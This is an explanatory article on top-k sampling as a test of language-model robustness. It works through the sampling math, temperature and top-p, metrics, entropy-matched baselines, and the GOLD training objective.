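# Widening top-k sampling as a test of how well language models withstand random decoding

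## How top-k sampling works and how the test is run

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule selects one. Top-k sampling is a rule that keeps only the k most probable tokens and draws one of them at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. When k is 1, the most probable token is always chosen. As k grows, less probable tokens start to appear, and on many tasks the text gets worse.

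Some researchers treat the size of that loss as a property of the trained model. They raise k, keep everything else fixed, and compare how fast the output of different models deteriorates. A model whose scores barely change may be robust to randomness, or it may place almost all its probability on a single token at nearly every step, so that the draw returns the same token at k = 50 as at k = 1 and hardly any randomness reaches the text. The main difficulty in interpreting the test is telling these two cases apart, which requires knowing exactly what a change in k does.

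### Choosing one token

The last layer of the model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive numbers that sum to one. Vocabularies typically contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. Softmax never returns zero, so every token has some probability, however small. Once the rule picks a token, the model adds it to the text, computes new probabilities from the longer text, and repeats the process.

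*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling a token to throwing a dart at a line of length one, where each token has a segment as long as its probability. In pure sampling, the dart can land anywhere on the line. Greedy decoding uses no dart and always picks the token with the longest segment. It maximises probability only one token at a time, so the finished text need not be the most probable text. Top-k sampling keeps only the k longest segments and stretches them to fill a line of length one before the dart is thrown.

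In symbols, let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on be the model's probabilities at one step, sorted from largest to smallest. Top-k sampling replaces them with

$$\tilde{p}_i = \frac{p_i}{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k} \quad \text{for } i \le k, \qquad \tilde{p}_i = 0 \quad \text{for } i > k.$$

Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, describe top-k sampling as two operations, selecting the k largest probabilities (with ties broken arbitrarily) and then dividing them by their sum. Setting k = 1 gives greedy decoding, and setting k to the size of the vocabulary gives pure sampling. Raising k therefore takes decoding from no randomness to all the randomness in the model's probabilities, which makes k a convenient single number to vary in an experiment.

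Top-k sampling began as a way to limit randomness. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, trained models to write stories using about 300,000 examples from a Reddit writing forum. Beam search, which keeps several highly probable partial texts and extends them in parallel, produced short, generic sentences. Unrestricted sampling risked picking very unlikely words, and the models had not been exposed to such mistakes in training. They therefore drew each word from the 10 most probable candidates. OpenAI's GPT-2 later used the same rule, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, credit the rule with a good part of that model's success at stories.

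### One step worked through

Suppose that at some step the most probable token has probability 0.50, the second 0.20 and the third 0.10. Ranks 4 and 5 together have 0.08, ranks 6 to 20 together have another 0.08, and the many thousands of remaining tokens share 0.04. The top five tokens have a total probability of 0.88 and the top twenty have 0.96, so top-k sampling divides each kept token's probability by 0.88 when k is 5 and by 0.96 when k is 20.

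| Rank of token | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 | Whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.568 | 0.521 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.227 | 0.208 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.114 | 0.104 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 5 together | 0 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 0.08 |
| 6 to 20 together | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.08 |
| All others together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The chance of drawing something other than the top token is zero at k = 1, about 43% at k = 5, 48% at k = 20 and 50% with nothing removed, so most of the departure from greedy decoding has already happened by k = 5. Going from 5 to 20 raises that chance by less than five percentage points, but it also introduces a one-in-twelve chance of drawing a token from ranks 6 to 20, which k = 5 excludes. A curve that starts at greedy decoding therefore combines the harm from choosing at random among a few good candidates, which appears almost at once, with the harm from letting in poorer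 ones, which comes later.

Increasing k also lowers the probability of each token already in the set. The combined probability of the tokens ranked 4 and 5 is highest at k = 5, where it exceeds what the model originally assigned them, and it falls with each token added after that.

### Temperature and top-p

Temperature divides every logit by a number T before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. In the earlier example with k = 3, the three candidates have probabilities 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125 at T = 1. These become 0.83, 0.13 and 0.03 at T = 0.5, and 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22 at T = 2. The ranking doesn't change, so the same three tokens are available at every temperature. Raising k, however, gives a chance to tokens that had none. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) describes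 k as controlling the size of the support, meaning the set of tokens with a probability above zero.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, p = 0.8 keeps three tokens, and p = 0.9 keeps nine if ranks 6 to 20 share their 0.08 equally. At a step where the first token has probability 0.95, p = 0.9 keeps only that token, while top-k sampling with k = 20 still keeps twenty. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because some contexts have tens or hundreds of reasonable next words and others have one, so no fixed k suits both.

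Temperature affects top-k and top-p sampling differently. *Top-nσ* (2024), which proposes another truncation rule, notes that the top-k set is the same at every temperature, whereas the top-p set grows as a higher temperature flattens the distribution. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) logged the candidate set, the tokens a rule allows at a given step, across ten models. Between temperature 1 and temperature 2, the median set grew from 2 tokens to about 90,000 under top-p 0.9 but stayed at about 50 under top-k with k = 50. These figures assume that the software applies temperature before truncating. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang do so by default, but llama.cpp truncates first, so its top-p set does not grow with temperature either. The order makes no difference for top-k sampling on its own.

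### Decoding noise and other kinds of noise

Decoding noise is the randomness that comes from the rule for picking tokens. Robustness research also covers other disturbances, such as misspelled prompts, blurred images, mislabelled training data, and small errors from rounding the weights to save memory. Disturbing the prompt or the weights changes the probabilities that the model computes, whereas a larger k changes only how a token is picked from those probabilities at the first step.

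From the second step on, the separation is less clean because the model also reads the token that was drawn. A poor draw then acts rather like a corrupted prompt produced by the decoder.

Runs can also differ unintentionally. Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of run-to-run differences into layers, and token sampling is only the first. Numerical details of the hardware and the way a server batches requests can shift the probabilities slightly before any token is drawn. Retrieved documents, live databases and tools are further sources of variation. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random generator, makes the draws repeat but does not control these other sources. Even greedy decoding can therefore produce different outputs between runs on a shared service.

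In *PROOF*, Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open-weight models multiple-choice questions about facts. They reworded the prompts in one set of runs and changed the decoder settings in another, and they advise against merging the results into a single robustness number.

### Running the test

The model's weights, the prompts, the temperature (usually 1), the length limit and the stopping rule must stay fixed throughout the test, and other truncation rules must be off. If a default top-p of 0.8 stayed on in the worked example, k = 5 and k = 20 would leave the same three candidates, and the curve between them would be flat because of top-p, not the model.

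The test also requires a choice of k values. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, used greedy decoding, k = 5 and k = 20. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, tried 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Wide gaps between the larger values make sense because each additional token usually adds less probability. The main comparison in Shi and colleagues reports each decoding rule at its best-scoring setting on each dataset. This is a sensible way to compare rules, but it doesn't show how quality changes with k, because k changes from one dataset to the next.

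Greedy decoding needs one output per prompt. At larger k a single output is only one random draw, so the tester draws several with different seeds and averages their scores. Pang and He averaged three runs. Chetvergov and colleagues ran 20 seeds and, separately, eight values of k on a fixed set of 1,849 questions. Repeating a test with different seeds gives some idea of how large a difference chance alone can produce. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) also reports such repeats in an appendix, running each experiment five times under pure sampling, on at most 300 questions per dataset, and varying only the random draws. The standard deviations were mostly two percentage points or less, so a one-point difference between neighbouring values of k means very little on a test of that size.

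Output length also matters because the model makes one draw per token. In the main runs of *PROOF*, 16 of the 18 models could output only one token, so a bad draw could spoil an answer but could not affect later text. Summarizing a news article takes dozens of draws or more, each conditioned on the earlier ones. The amount of decoding noise can therefore differ greatly between two models with the same k if one writes longer outputs.

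The tester then scores every output, averages the scores at each k, and plots the averages against k.

### The scores on the vertical axis

BLEU, the usual score for translation, measures how many of the short word sequences in an output also occur in a human reference text, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. ROUGE measures a similar overlap for summaries. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Task accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. For programming, pass@1 is the share of problems for which a single generated program passes automatic tests. MAUVE compares a whole collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones, so a model that writes the same fluent paragraph every time scores badly.

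Human raters either grade single outputs or choose between two. Pang and He collected judgements on 200 pairs for each of three tasks; three crowdworkers judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. More recent work often uses another language model as the rater. For example, Roush and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b grade passages of about 1,500 tokens on a scale from 1 to 10.

The meaning of a fall in the curve depends on which of these metrics is plotted. Fan and colleagues rejected BLEU and ROUGE for stories because they wanted viable new stories, not one particular story. The same objection applies less strongly to summaries and translations. If sampling picks a good synonym ranked fourth, BLEU can fall even though a reader would see nothing wrong, so some of the decline in a BLEU curve may come from harmless rewording. Accuracy avoids this problem, but it measures only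 the answer and ignores the rest of the output.

### Comparing two curves

Three common ways to compare models at a given k are the absolute score, the drop in points from greedy decoding, and retention, which is a model's score at that k divided by its greedy score. These measures can rank models differently even on very simple data, as in the invented scores below.

| Model | Greedy score | Score at k = 20 | Drop | Retention |
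|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| B | 40 | 34 | 6 | 85% |
| C | 20 | 19 | 1 | 95% |

Model B is more robust than A when measured by drop, but less robust when measured by retention. Model C ranks first on both measures, yet performs worst at k = 20. The absolute score is therefore the better basis for choosing a model to deploy at that setting. Retention suits the narrower question of how much of its own performance a model keeps.

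A ratio is useful because equal drops in accuracy can be different shares of what each model started with. *Too Big to Fool* (2024), a study of misleading prompts, compares a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 60% to 55%. Both lose five points, but the first loses 6.25% of its accuracy and the second 8.33%. *Robust Onion* (2026) applies the same ratio as retention to object detectors on noisy images and describes it as independent of absolute performance. But it also reports a linear relationship between accuracy and the ratio across the models it tests, so dividing by the baseline does not guarantee a fair comparison between strong and weak models.

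The result also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after dividing. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) examines the performance drop rate, which is one minus this ratio, calculated for each example. The rate is undefined when the original score is zero and the new score is not. It also gives large rises more weight than equally large falls. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of minus 700%, so a few such rises can swamp an average. Averaging the scores over all prompts before dividing avoids most of these problems.

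Guessing also distorts retention on multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that falls from 50% to 40% has a retention of 80%, but blind guessing alone would score 25%. Chetvergov and colleagues correct their accuracies with the formula (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is accuracy and c is the chance rate. This correction lowers the retention in the example from 80% to 60%.

Retention also depends on greedy decoding being a fair baseline, which it usually is for translation or arithmetic. In open-ended writing, greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive loops, so a model can score higher at k = 20 than at k = 1. The resulting retention above 100% reflects a poor baseline more than tolerance of noise.

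## Why a larger k lowers quality, and why training changes the size of the drop

At almost every step, a language model gives some probability to tokens that would spoil the text. Most of them rank below the good candidates, so greedy decoding rarely picks one, but each increase in k lets the sampler choose from more of them. How much quality drops depends on how much probability those tokens have, which depends partly on the training objective.

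### Why maximum likelihood leaves probability on bad tokens

In maximum likelihood training, a model learns to predict each next token in human text. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

Suppose a model spreads 4% of its probability over thousands of tokens that no writer would use in the context. This leaves 4% less probability for the sensible tokens, which adds only about 0.04 to the average loss (using natural logarithms). If the model instead gives a probability of one in a million to a single word that writers use one time in a hundred, the average loss rises by about 0.08, twice as much.

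If a model cannot separate impossible tokens from rare ones, it gets a lower loss by giving all of them a little probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) describe this as hedging in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*. They add that language models often train for a single pass over the data, so every batch of text is new and may contain unexpected words. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) observe in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* that softmax gives every token some probability, even though grammar and meaning rule out most tokens in most contexts.

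### Recall and precision

Let P be the distribution of human text at some step and Q the model's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are, and its value depends on which of them comes first:

$$\text{forward: } D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Maximum likelihood training minimises the forward divergence, which weights each token by how often people use it and becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a token that people use. The reverse divergence weights each token by how often the model would produce it, so it is large when the model often produces text that people would hardly ever write.

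As an example, suppose that people choose each of two good tokens with probability 0.4995 and a bad token with probability 0.001.

| Model | First good token | Second good token | Bad token | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Narrow | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 1.30 | 0.60 |

The broad model has the lower forward divergence, although it would produce the bad token one time in five. Reverse divergence is lower for the narrow model, even though that model gives one of the two good tokens almost no probability.

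Researchers often describe this trade-off in terms of precision and recall. Verine and colleagues define precision as the share of a model's output that is plausible as human text, and recall as the share of human text that the model could produce. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, link forward measures to recall and reverse measures to precision, and argue that maximum likelihood favours recall. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* attributes models' ability to generate valid new sequences to the broad support that forward KL produces. But someone who reads a single output is more likely to notice low precision than low recall.

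Meister and colleagues tested whether truncation trades recall for precision. They applied five sampling rules, including top-k sampling and temperature, to two sizes of GPT-2 and a small GPT-Neo model, and compared the altered probabilities with those of a reference model, the much larger GPT-J. Stronger truncation generally worsened the recall measure and improved the precision measure, but the best MAUVE scores came at intermediate settings. The precision measure is best when all the probability is on the reference model's top token, so a model can do well on precision by producing very little variety.

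Some other training methods put more weight on precision, and Verine and colleagues show that GOLD, the objective tested in the next section, is one of them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, shows that this procedure minimises a reverse KL divergence. The target is the starting model reweighted towards high reward, not the distribution of human text. Models trained in these ways should put less probability on bad tokens and lose less quality as k grows, but they may also put less probability on good alternatives.

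### Truncation as the removal of smoothing

Older language models relied on counts. A 5-gram model estimates the probability of a word from how often it followed the previous four words in the training text. A continuation that never occurred gets probability zero, and a single such continuation in a test text makes the loss infinite. The usual remedy was smoothing, which gives every word a little probability. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Hewitt describes a simple version that mixes 99% of the counted distribution with 1% of a uniform one.

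Smoothing helps a model score text but harms the text it generates. Every five-word sequence from an unsmoothed 5-gram model occurred somewhere in the training data, so the output is at least locally coherent. Once a smoothed model draws a word from the uniform part of its distribution, the last four words form a sequence that never occurred in the training data. The next word therefore comes from the uniform part too, and the output quickly turns into nonsense.

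Hewitt and colleagues propose that neural models behave as if they were mixtures of the same kind, although nobody adds the smoothing by hand:

$$Q(x) = \lambda P(x) + (1-\lambda)\,U(x),$$

where U is close to uniform and λ is close to 1. On this account, truncation tries to undo the smoothing by recovering the set of tokens for which P(x) is above zero. Cutting too few tokens leaves bad continuations, and cutting too many loses variety. A fixed k can do the first after "My name" and the second after "The".

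Sampling without truncation can considerably lower text quality. Hewitt and colleagues list MAUVE scores for it of 0.59, 0.37, 0.85 and 0.88 for the four sizes of GPT-2, from smallest to largest. With top-p, the scores were between 0.87 and 0.94. They also used the smoothing account to design a truncation rule called η-sampling, which removes a token only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to the spread of the distribution. Human raters preferred its long documents to those from top-p by 159 judgements to 118, with 17 ties. This is more direct evidence for the rule than for the smoothing account.

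The smoothing account explains the harm from pure sampling better than the harm from moderate values of k. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and λ = 0.8, smoothing gives each token a probability of about 0.000004. It would give the 17 tokens at ranks 4 to 20 a total of less than 0.0001, but they have 0.16 in the earlier worked example. Most of the harm between k = 1 and k = 20 must therefore come from tokens with substantial probability, such as words that people write in similar contexts but that are wrong in this translation or calculation.

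Noarov and colleagues provide a mathematical justification for the form of top-k sampling. Their decoder looks for a distribution close to the model's own but charges a fixed cost c for every token it keeps. If closeness is a KL divergence and the kept tokens have a total probability of m, the best choice is to divide each of their probabilities by m, as top-k sampling does. The divergence is then −log m, so the decoder picks the k that minimises

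$$-\log(p_1+\dots+p_k) + ck.$$

They prove that keeping the most probable tokens is optimal for a broad class of divergences, and that the objective they minimize is convex in k, so the best k can be found quickly. The best k changes from step to step. With c = 0.1, the decoder keeps three tokens in the worked example, but only one if the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.06. The theory therefore justifies ranking tokens by probability and rescaling the ones kept, but not using a fixed k. Because the target is the model's own probabilities, the theory also can't be used to identify which tokens are bad.

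### The chance of a bad draw

Call a token acceptable if the output can still be good after it, and let A be the set of acceptable tokens at some step. The chance of a bad draw is the share of the kept probability that lies outside A:

$$b_k = \frac{\sum_{i\le k,\; i\notin A} p_i}{\sum_{i\le k} p_i}.$$

When k grows by one, the chance of sampling an unacceptable token rises if the added token is unacceptable and falls if it is acceptable (unless the chance is already zero). A larger k therefore does no harm at a step with a hundred good continuations, and does the most harm at steps where only the few most likely tokens are good.

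If only the top three tokens in the worked example are acceptable, unacceptable tokens make up 0.08 of the 0.88 probability kept at k = 5, or 9.1%. At k = 20, they make up 0.16 of 0.96, or 16.7%. A more concentrated model might rank the same tokens in the same order but give the top three probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.02. Ranks 4 and 5 share 0.008, ranks 6 to 20 share another 0.008, and the remaining tokens share 0.004. This model's chance of drawing an unacceptable token is 0.8% at k = 5 and 1.6% at k = 20.

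If every step looks like this and one bad token ruins the output, the share of clean outputs after n steps is (1 − b_k)ⁿ. The table shows this share for 20 steps and labels the original model "spread-out".

| k | Spread-out: bad draw per step | Spread-out: clean outputs | Concentrated: bad draw per step | Concentrated: clean outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 15% | 0.8% | 85% |
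| 20 | 16.7% | 3% | 1.6% | 72% |
| Whole vocabulary | 20% | 1% | 2% | 67% |

The two models rank the tokens identically, and their greedy outputs are equally good. Raising k from 5 to 20 roughly doubles the chance of a bad draw for both. The concentrated model has the flatter curve only because its chance of a bad draw is much smaller at k = 5.

A small chance of sampling from the tail at each step adds up over a long text. Meister and colleagues give the example of a model with 0.1% of its probability in the tail at each step. Over 200 tokens, pure sampling has about an 18% chance of drawing from the tail at least once.

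The calculation assumes that the chance of a bad draw is the same at every step and does not depend on earlier draws. Real chances vary, and variation between prompts has a large effect. Suppose the spread-out model at k = 5 never draws a bad token on half of the prompts and draws one at 18.2% of steps on the other half. The average is still 9.1%, but the share of clean outputs rises from 15% to 51%, because every output on the first half is clean. The figures in the table therefore illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for a real model.

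The calculation also assumes that an output can never be good again after a bad draw. In practice, a model may correct a mistake or continue sensibly after an odd word. If the spread-out model recovered from nine in ten bad draws, its share of clean outputs at k = 20 would be 71%, almost the same as the 72% for a concentrated model that never recovers. A score at a single k cannot distinguish these two models. A later section covers experiments that try to do so.

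### How temperature alone can flatten the curve

The main objection to the test is that lowering the temperature can flatten a model's curve without any training. A temperature below 1 leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged, so the greedy output and its score stay the same. But it makes drawing an unacceptable token less likely at every k above 1 if, as in this example, the unacceptable tokens rank below the acceptable ones.

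At a temperature of 0.5, the spread-out model's chance of a bad draw falls to 1.1% at k = 5 and 1.2% at k = 20, assuming that the tokens within each group of ranks are equally probable. Its share of clean outputs over 20 steps rises from 15% to 81% at k = 5 and from 3% to 79% at k = 20. The model has learned nothing new, and it ranks the same candidates in the same order even after a bad draw, so it is no better at knowing how to continue from a mistake. A flat curve alone therefore cannot show that a model has better knowledge or can recover from mistakes.

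Noarov and colleagues measured the effect in Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. They used top-k sampling with k set to the average number of tokens that their own decoder kept, which was smaller when the decoder applied a higher penalty for each token kept. At temperature 0.3, accuracy was between 83% and 86% with either the smaller or the larger k. At temperature 1, it was 81% with the smaller k and about 79% with the larger. At temperature 1.5, it was 76% with the smaller k and either 43% or 59% with the larger, depending on which version of their decoder determined k. The values of k also varied with temperature, so comparisons across temperatures do not hold k fixed, but the model's weights were the same throughout.

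*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives the common decoding rules from one optimisation problem, in which temperature sets how strongly the decoder favours a spread-out distribution and a separate constraint limits the candidates. This helps explain why k and temperature need separate treatment. Even when every model runs at temperature 1, some have more concentrated distributions than others because of their training.

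The same objection changed the conclusions of earlier research on text generators. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) examined generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator trains against a classifier that tries to tell generated text from real text. Several GANs had beaten maximum likelihood models on quality. In one synthetic task, a fixed network produced the "real" text, so researchers could score samples by their probability under that network, with lower scores being better. The best GAN in the comparison scored 6.91, while a maximum likelihood model scored 9.40 at temperature 1 and 5.50 at temperature 0.4. Caccia and colleagues warn that models may have different "implicit" temperatures, which can bias a comparison at a single setting.

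In the limiting case, a model always gives one answer, and its retention is exactly 100% at every k, however mediocre the answer, as long as its greedy score is above zero. Such a model can still score well on quality. Caccia and colleagues note that repeating a single good sentence gets a perfect score on the version of BLEU used for GANs.

Training can concentrate a model's probability on a few outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses training that rewards valid outputs and gives nothing for invalid ones. A model can easily learn to produce one valid output by giving high probability to the right token at each position. Spreading probability over all valid outputs in the right proportions is much harder, because the model must coordinate its choices at every branching point. The paper therefore predicts that training will tend to collapse onto a few outputs if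 the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak. The prediction is qualitative and does not give the amount of collapse in any particular model.

### Sharpening the baseline to equal entropy

To address this objection, the tester should compare the trained model with the baseline model sharpened to the same entropy before crediting the training method with robustness. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is zero when one token has all the probability and increases as the probability spreads out. The tester measures the average entropy per step of both models on the same prefixes, finds the temperature at which the baseline's entropy matches the trained model's, and then runs both models at the same values of k, with the baseline at that temperature.

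In the two-model example, the spread-out model has an entropy of about 2.1 nats and the concentrated model about 0.5, with a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Lowering the spread-out model's temperature to about 0.45 makes the entropies equal. This sharpened baseline produces 88% clean outputs at k = 5 and 87% at k = 20, compared with 85% and 72% for the concentrated model. Matching the entropies reverses the result of a comparison at temperature 1, which would have favoured the concentrated model by a wide margin. Lowering the temperature shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, so tokens ranked 6 to 20 have 0.06% of the probability in the sharpened baseline, compared with 0.8% in the concentrated model.

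If a trained model still does better than the sharpened baseline at large k, its average concentration cannot fully explain the difference. The model may rank the candidates better, concentrate probability at more useful steps, or recover better from bad draws. The scores at k = 1 help identify better ranking, since sharpening doesn't change the baseline's greedy score.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) uses a similar control in the opposite direction. It studies a reinforcement learning method that varies the sampling temperature during training and leaves the model with higher entropy. To check whether a higher temperature alone would do the same, the paper also tests a standard algorithm, PPO, with all training samples drawn at a raised temperature. On a puzzle game called FrozenLake, PPO at temperature 1.5 reached a similar entropy but did not bring the same increase in the range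 of problems solved over many attempts. Models with similar entropy can therefore behave differently.

Sharpening each token's distribution differs from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. Karan and Du (2025) prove this in *Reasoning with Sampling* for the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete text to a power and rescales. Suppose one first token has probability 0.4 and a single possible continuation, while another has probability 0.6 and three equally likely continuations. Squaring the token probabilities gives the first token a 31% chance. Squaring the probabilities of the four complete texts gives it a 57% chance, because its one text has probability 0.4 and each of the others has 0.2. Sharpening whole texts can therefore change the greedy output. Ordinary temperature leaves that output unchanged, so it is the right control for the objection to the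 k test.

Whole-text sharpening is still a strong baseline for judging what training adds. Karan and Du approximated it by repeatedly regenerating parts of an answer and accepting or rejecting each change according to the base model's probabilities. On mathematics, base models sampled this way nearly matched models trained with reinforcement learning, and they did better on some tasks outside the training domain. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) also found sharpening at generation time competitive with reinforcement learning in models with 3 billion parameters. The reason for these gains is disputed. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that such samplers do not reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation, and that generating several answers and selecting one with a suitable grading rule gives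 most of the same benefit.

Training can also do more than sharpen. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess and compared the probability of every legal move before and after reinforcement learning. For a model with 50 million parameters, they could best approximate the effect of training with a single exponent by raising the earlier model's probabilities to the power 1.35, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.74. This removed only 17% of the difference between the two sets of probabilities. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. A single temperature cannot change the order of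 the moves, so a sharpened baseline would not reproduce the promoted correct moves or the uneven strengthening of wrong ones.

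## The direct experiment: maximum likelihood against GOLD

Pang and He made the clearest use of the test in a paper they released in September 2020 and revised in 2021 for ICLR, a machine learning conference. They trained the same architectures with maximum likelihood and with their own objective, GOLD (generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations), and scored the models under greedy decoding and top-k sampling. The GOLD models lost much less quality as k grew, and Pang and He describe them as "less sensitive to decoding algorithms". But GOLD also concentrates a model's probability on fewer tokens, which could by itself reduce the loss of quality as k grows.

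### How GOLD trains a model

GOLD treats writing as a reinforcement learning problem. The language model is the policy, each next token is an action, and the state is the input plus the text so far. GOLD treats the reference texts as demonstrations by someone else and learns only from them, not from the model's own outputs. *An Understanding of Learning from Demonstrations for Neural Text Generation* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a step-by-step explanation of the method, says this is because, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens or more, a model that explores freely would mostly write ungrammatical or irrelevant text that receives no reward.

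Training has four steps:

1. Train a model with maximum likelihood. It becomes the starting point for GOLD, and a fixed copy of it serves as a scorer.
2. Take a batch of reference texts. For each token, look up the probability that a frozen copy of the current model gives it after the preceding reference tokens. This probability is the token's weight, unless it is below a small constant u, in which case the weight is u.
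3. Multiply the weight by an estimated return, which is a score for this token and the rest of the text, and update the model.
4. From time to time, replace the frozen copy with the current model, and continue.

The two objectives push the model in these directions for a single reference text:

$$\text{maximum likelihood:}\quad \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

$$\text{GOLD:}\quad \sum_t \max\big(u,\ \tilde{\pi}(y_t \mid s_t)\big)\;\hat{R}_t\;\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

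Here π is the model being trained, π̃ is its frozen copy, y_t is the reference token at position t, s_t is the input with the earlier reference tokens, and R̂_t is the estimated return. Maximum likelihood gives every reference token a weight of 1. Under GOLD, a token with probability 0.5 gets ten times the weight of a token with probability 0.05, if their returns are equal and u is at most 0.05.

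The weight comes from importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution using samples from another. GOLD needs an average over texts that the model would write, but its data are texts that people wrote, so each sample is weighted by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the process that produced the data. An exact correction at position t would multiply the ratios for all tokens up to t. Pang and He found that this product made training slow and sensitive to its settings, so they kept only the ratio for the current token. They also could not know the probability of a human demonstration, so they assumed that all N demonstrations were equally likely. This makes the denominator constant, so the weight varies only with the model's probability for the token.

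Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call this assumption restrictive in *On the Generalization of SFT* and derive the same kind of weight without it. They show that the maximum likelihood gradient is equivalent to a reinforcement learning gradient in which the model earns a reward only for reproducing the reference exactly, multiplied by one over the probability of that reference. They cancel this extra factor by multiplying by the probability. In practice, they apply the weight to each token separately, as GOLD does, but without an estimated return.

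GOLD has three versions of the return. GOLD-δ gives a reward of 1 for completing a reference text, so if later rewards are not discounted, every reference token has the same return and only the weight matters. The other two use probabilities from the fixed maximum likelihood model, on the view that a reference text is better if that model finds it likely. GOLD-p adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, so one very unlikely token drags down the whole sum. GOLD-s adds up the probabilities themselves:

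$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\; p_{\text{MLE}}(y_{t'} \mid s_{t'}),$$

where γ is a discount factor that can give later tokens less influence. One unlikely token then costs at most one term of the sum. GOLD-s is the version in the decoding comparison below.

### Why the weights concentrate probability

ICLR Blog Track uses the words "wrote" and "authored" to illustrate a side effect of the weighting. Both are correct, but if the model assigns a higher probability to "wrote", GOLD makes that word even more likely and "authored" less likely.

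Suppose 60% of reference texts continue a given context with "wrote" and 40% with "authored", the maximum likelihood model has learned these proportions exactly, and the returns are equal. The frozen copy gives the words weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The best fit to the weighted data makes each word's probability proportional to its frequency times its weight. These products are 0.36 and 0.16, so the probabilities become 69% and 31%. After the next refresh, the frozen copy holds these new probabilities and the imbalance grows again.

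| Rounds of training | "wrote" | "authored" | Equivalent temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 69.2% | 30.8% | 1/2 |
| 2 | 77.1% | 22.9% | 1/3 |
| 3 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 1/4 |
| 10 | 98.9% | 1.1% | 1/11 |

The last column gives the temperature at which the original model would have the same probabilities. In this idealised case, each refresh is exactly equivalent to lowering the temperature.

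*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for Wu and colleagues' method, which updates the weights at every step. If every step reaches its optimum, each one multiplies the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by the ratio of their frequencies in the data, and the most frequent token eventually has all the probability. In actual training, Hu and colleagues found that entropy fell sharply and the top token's probability rose quickly under this weighting, while ordinary fine-tuning left the distribution comparatively flat.

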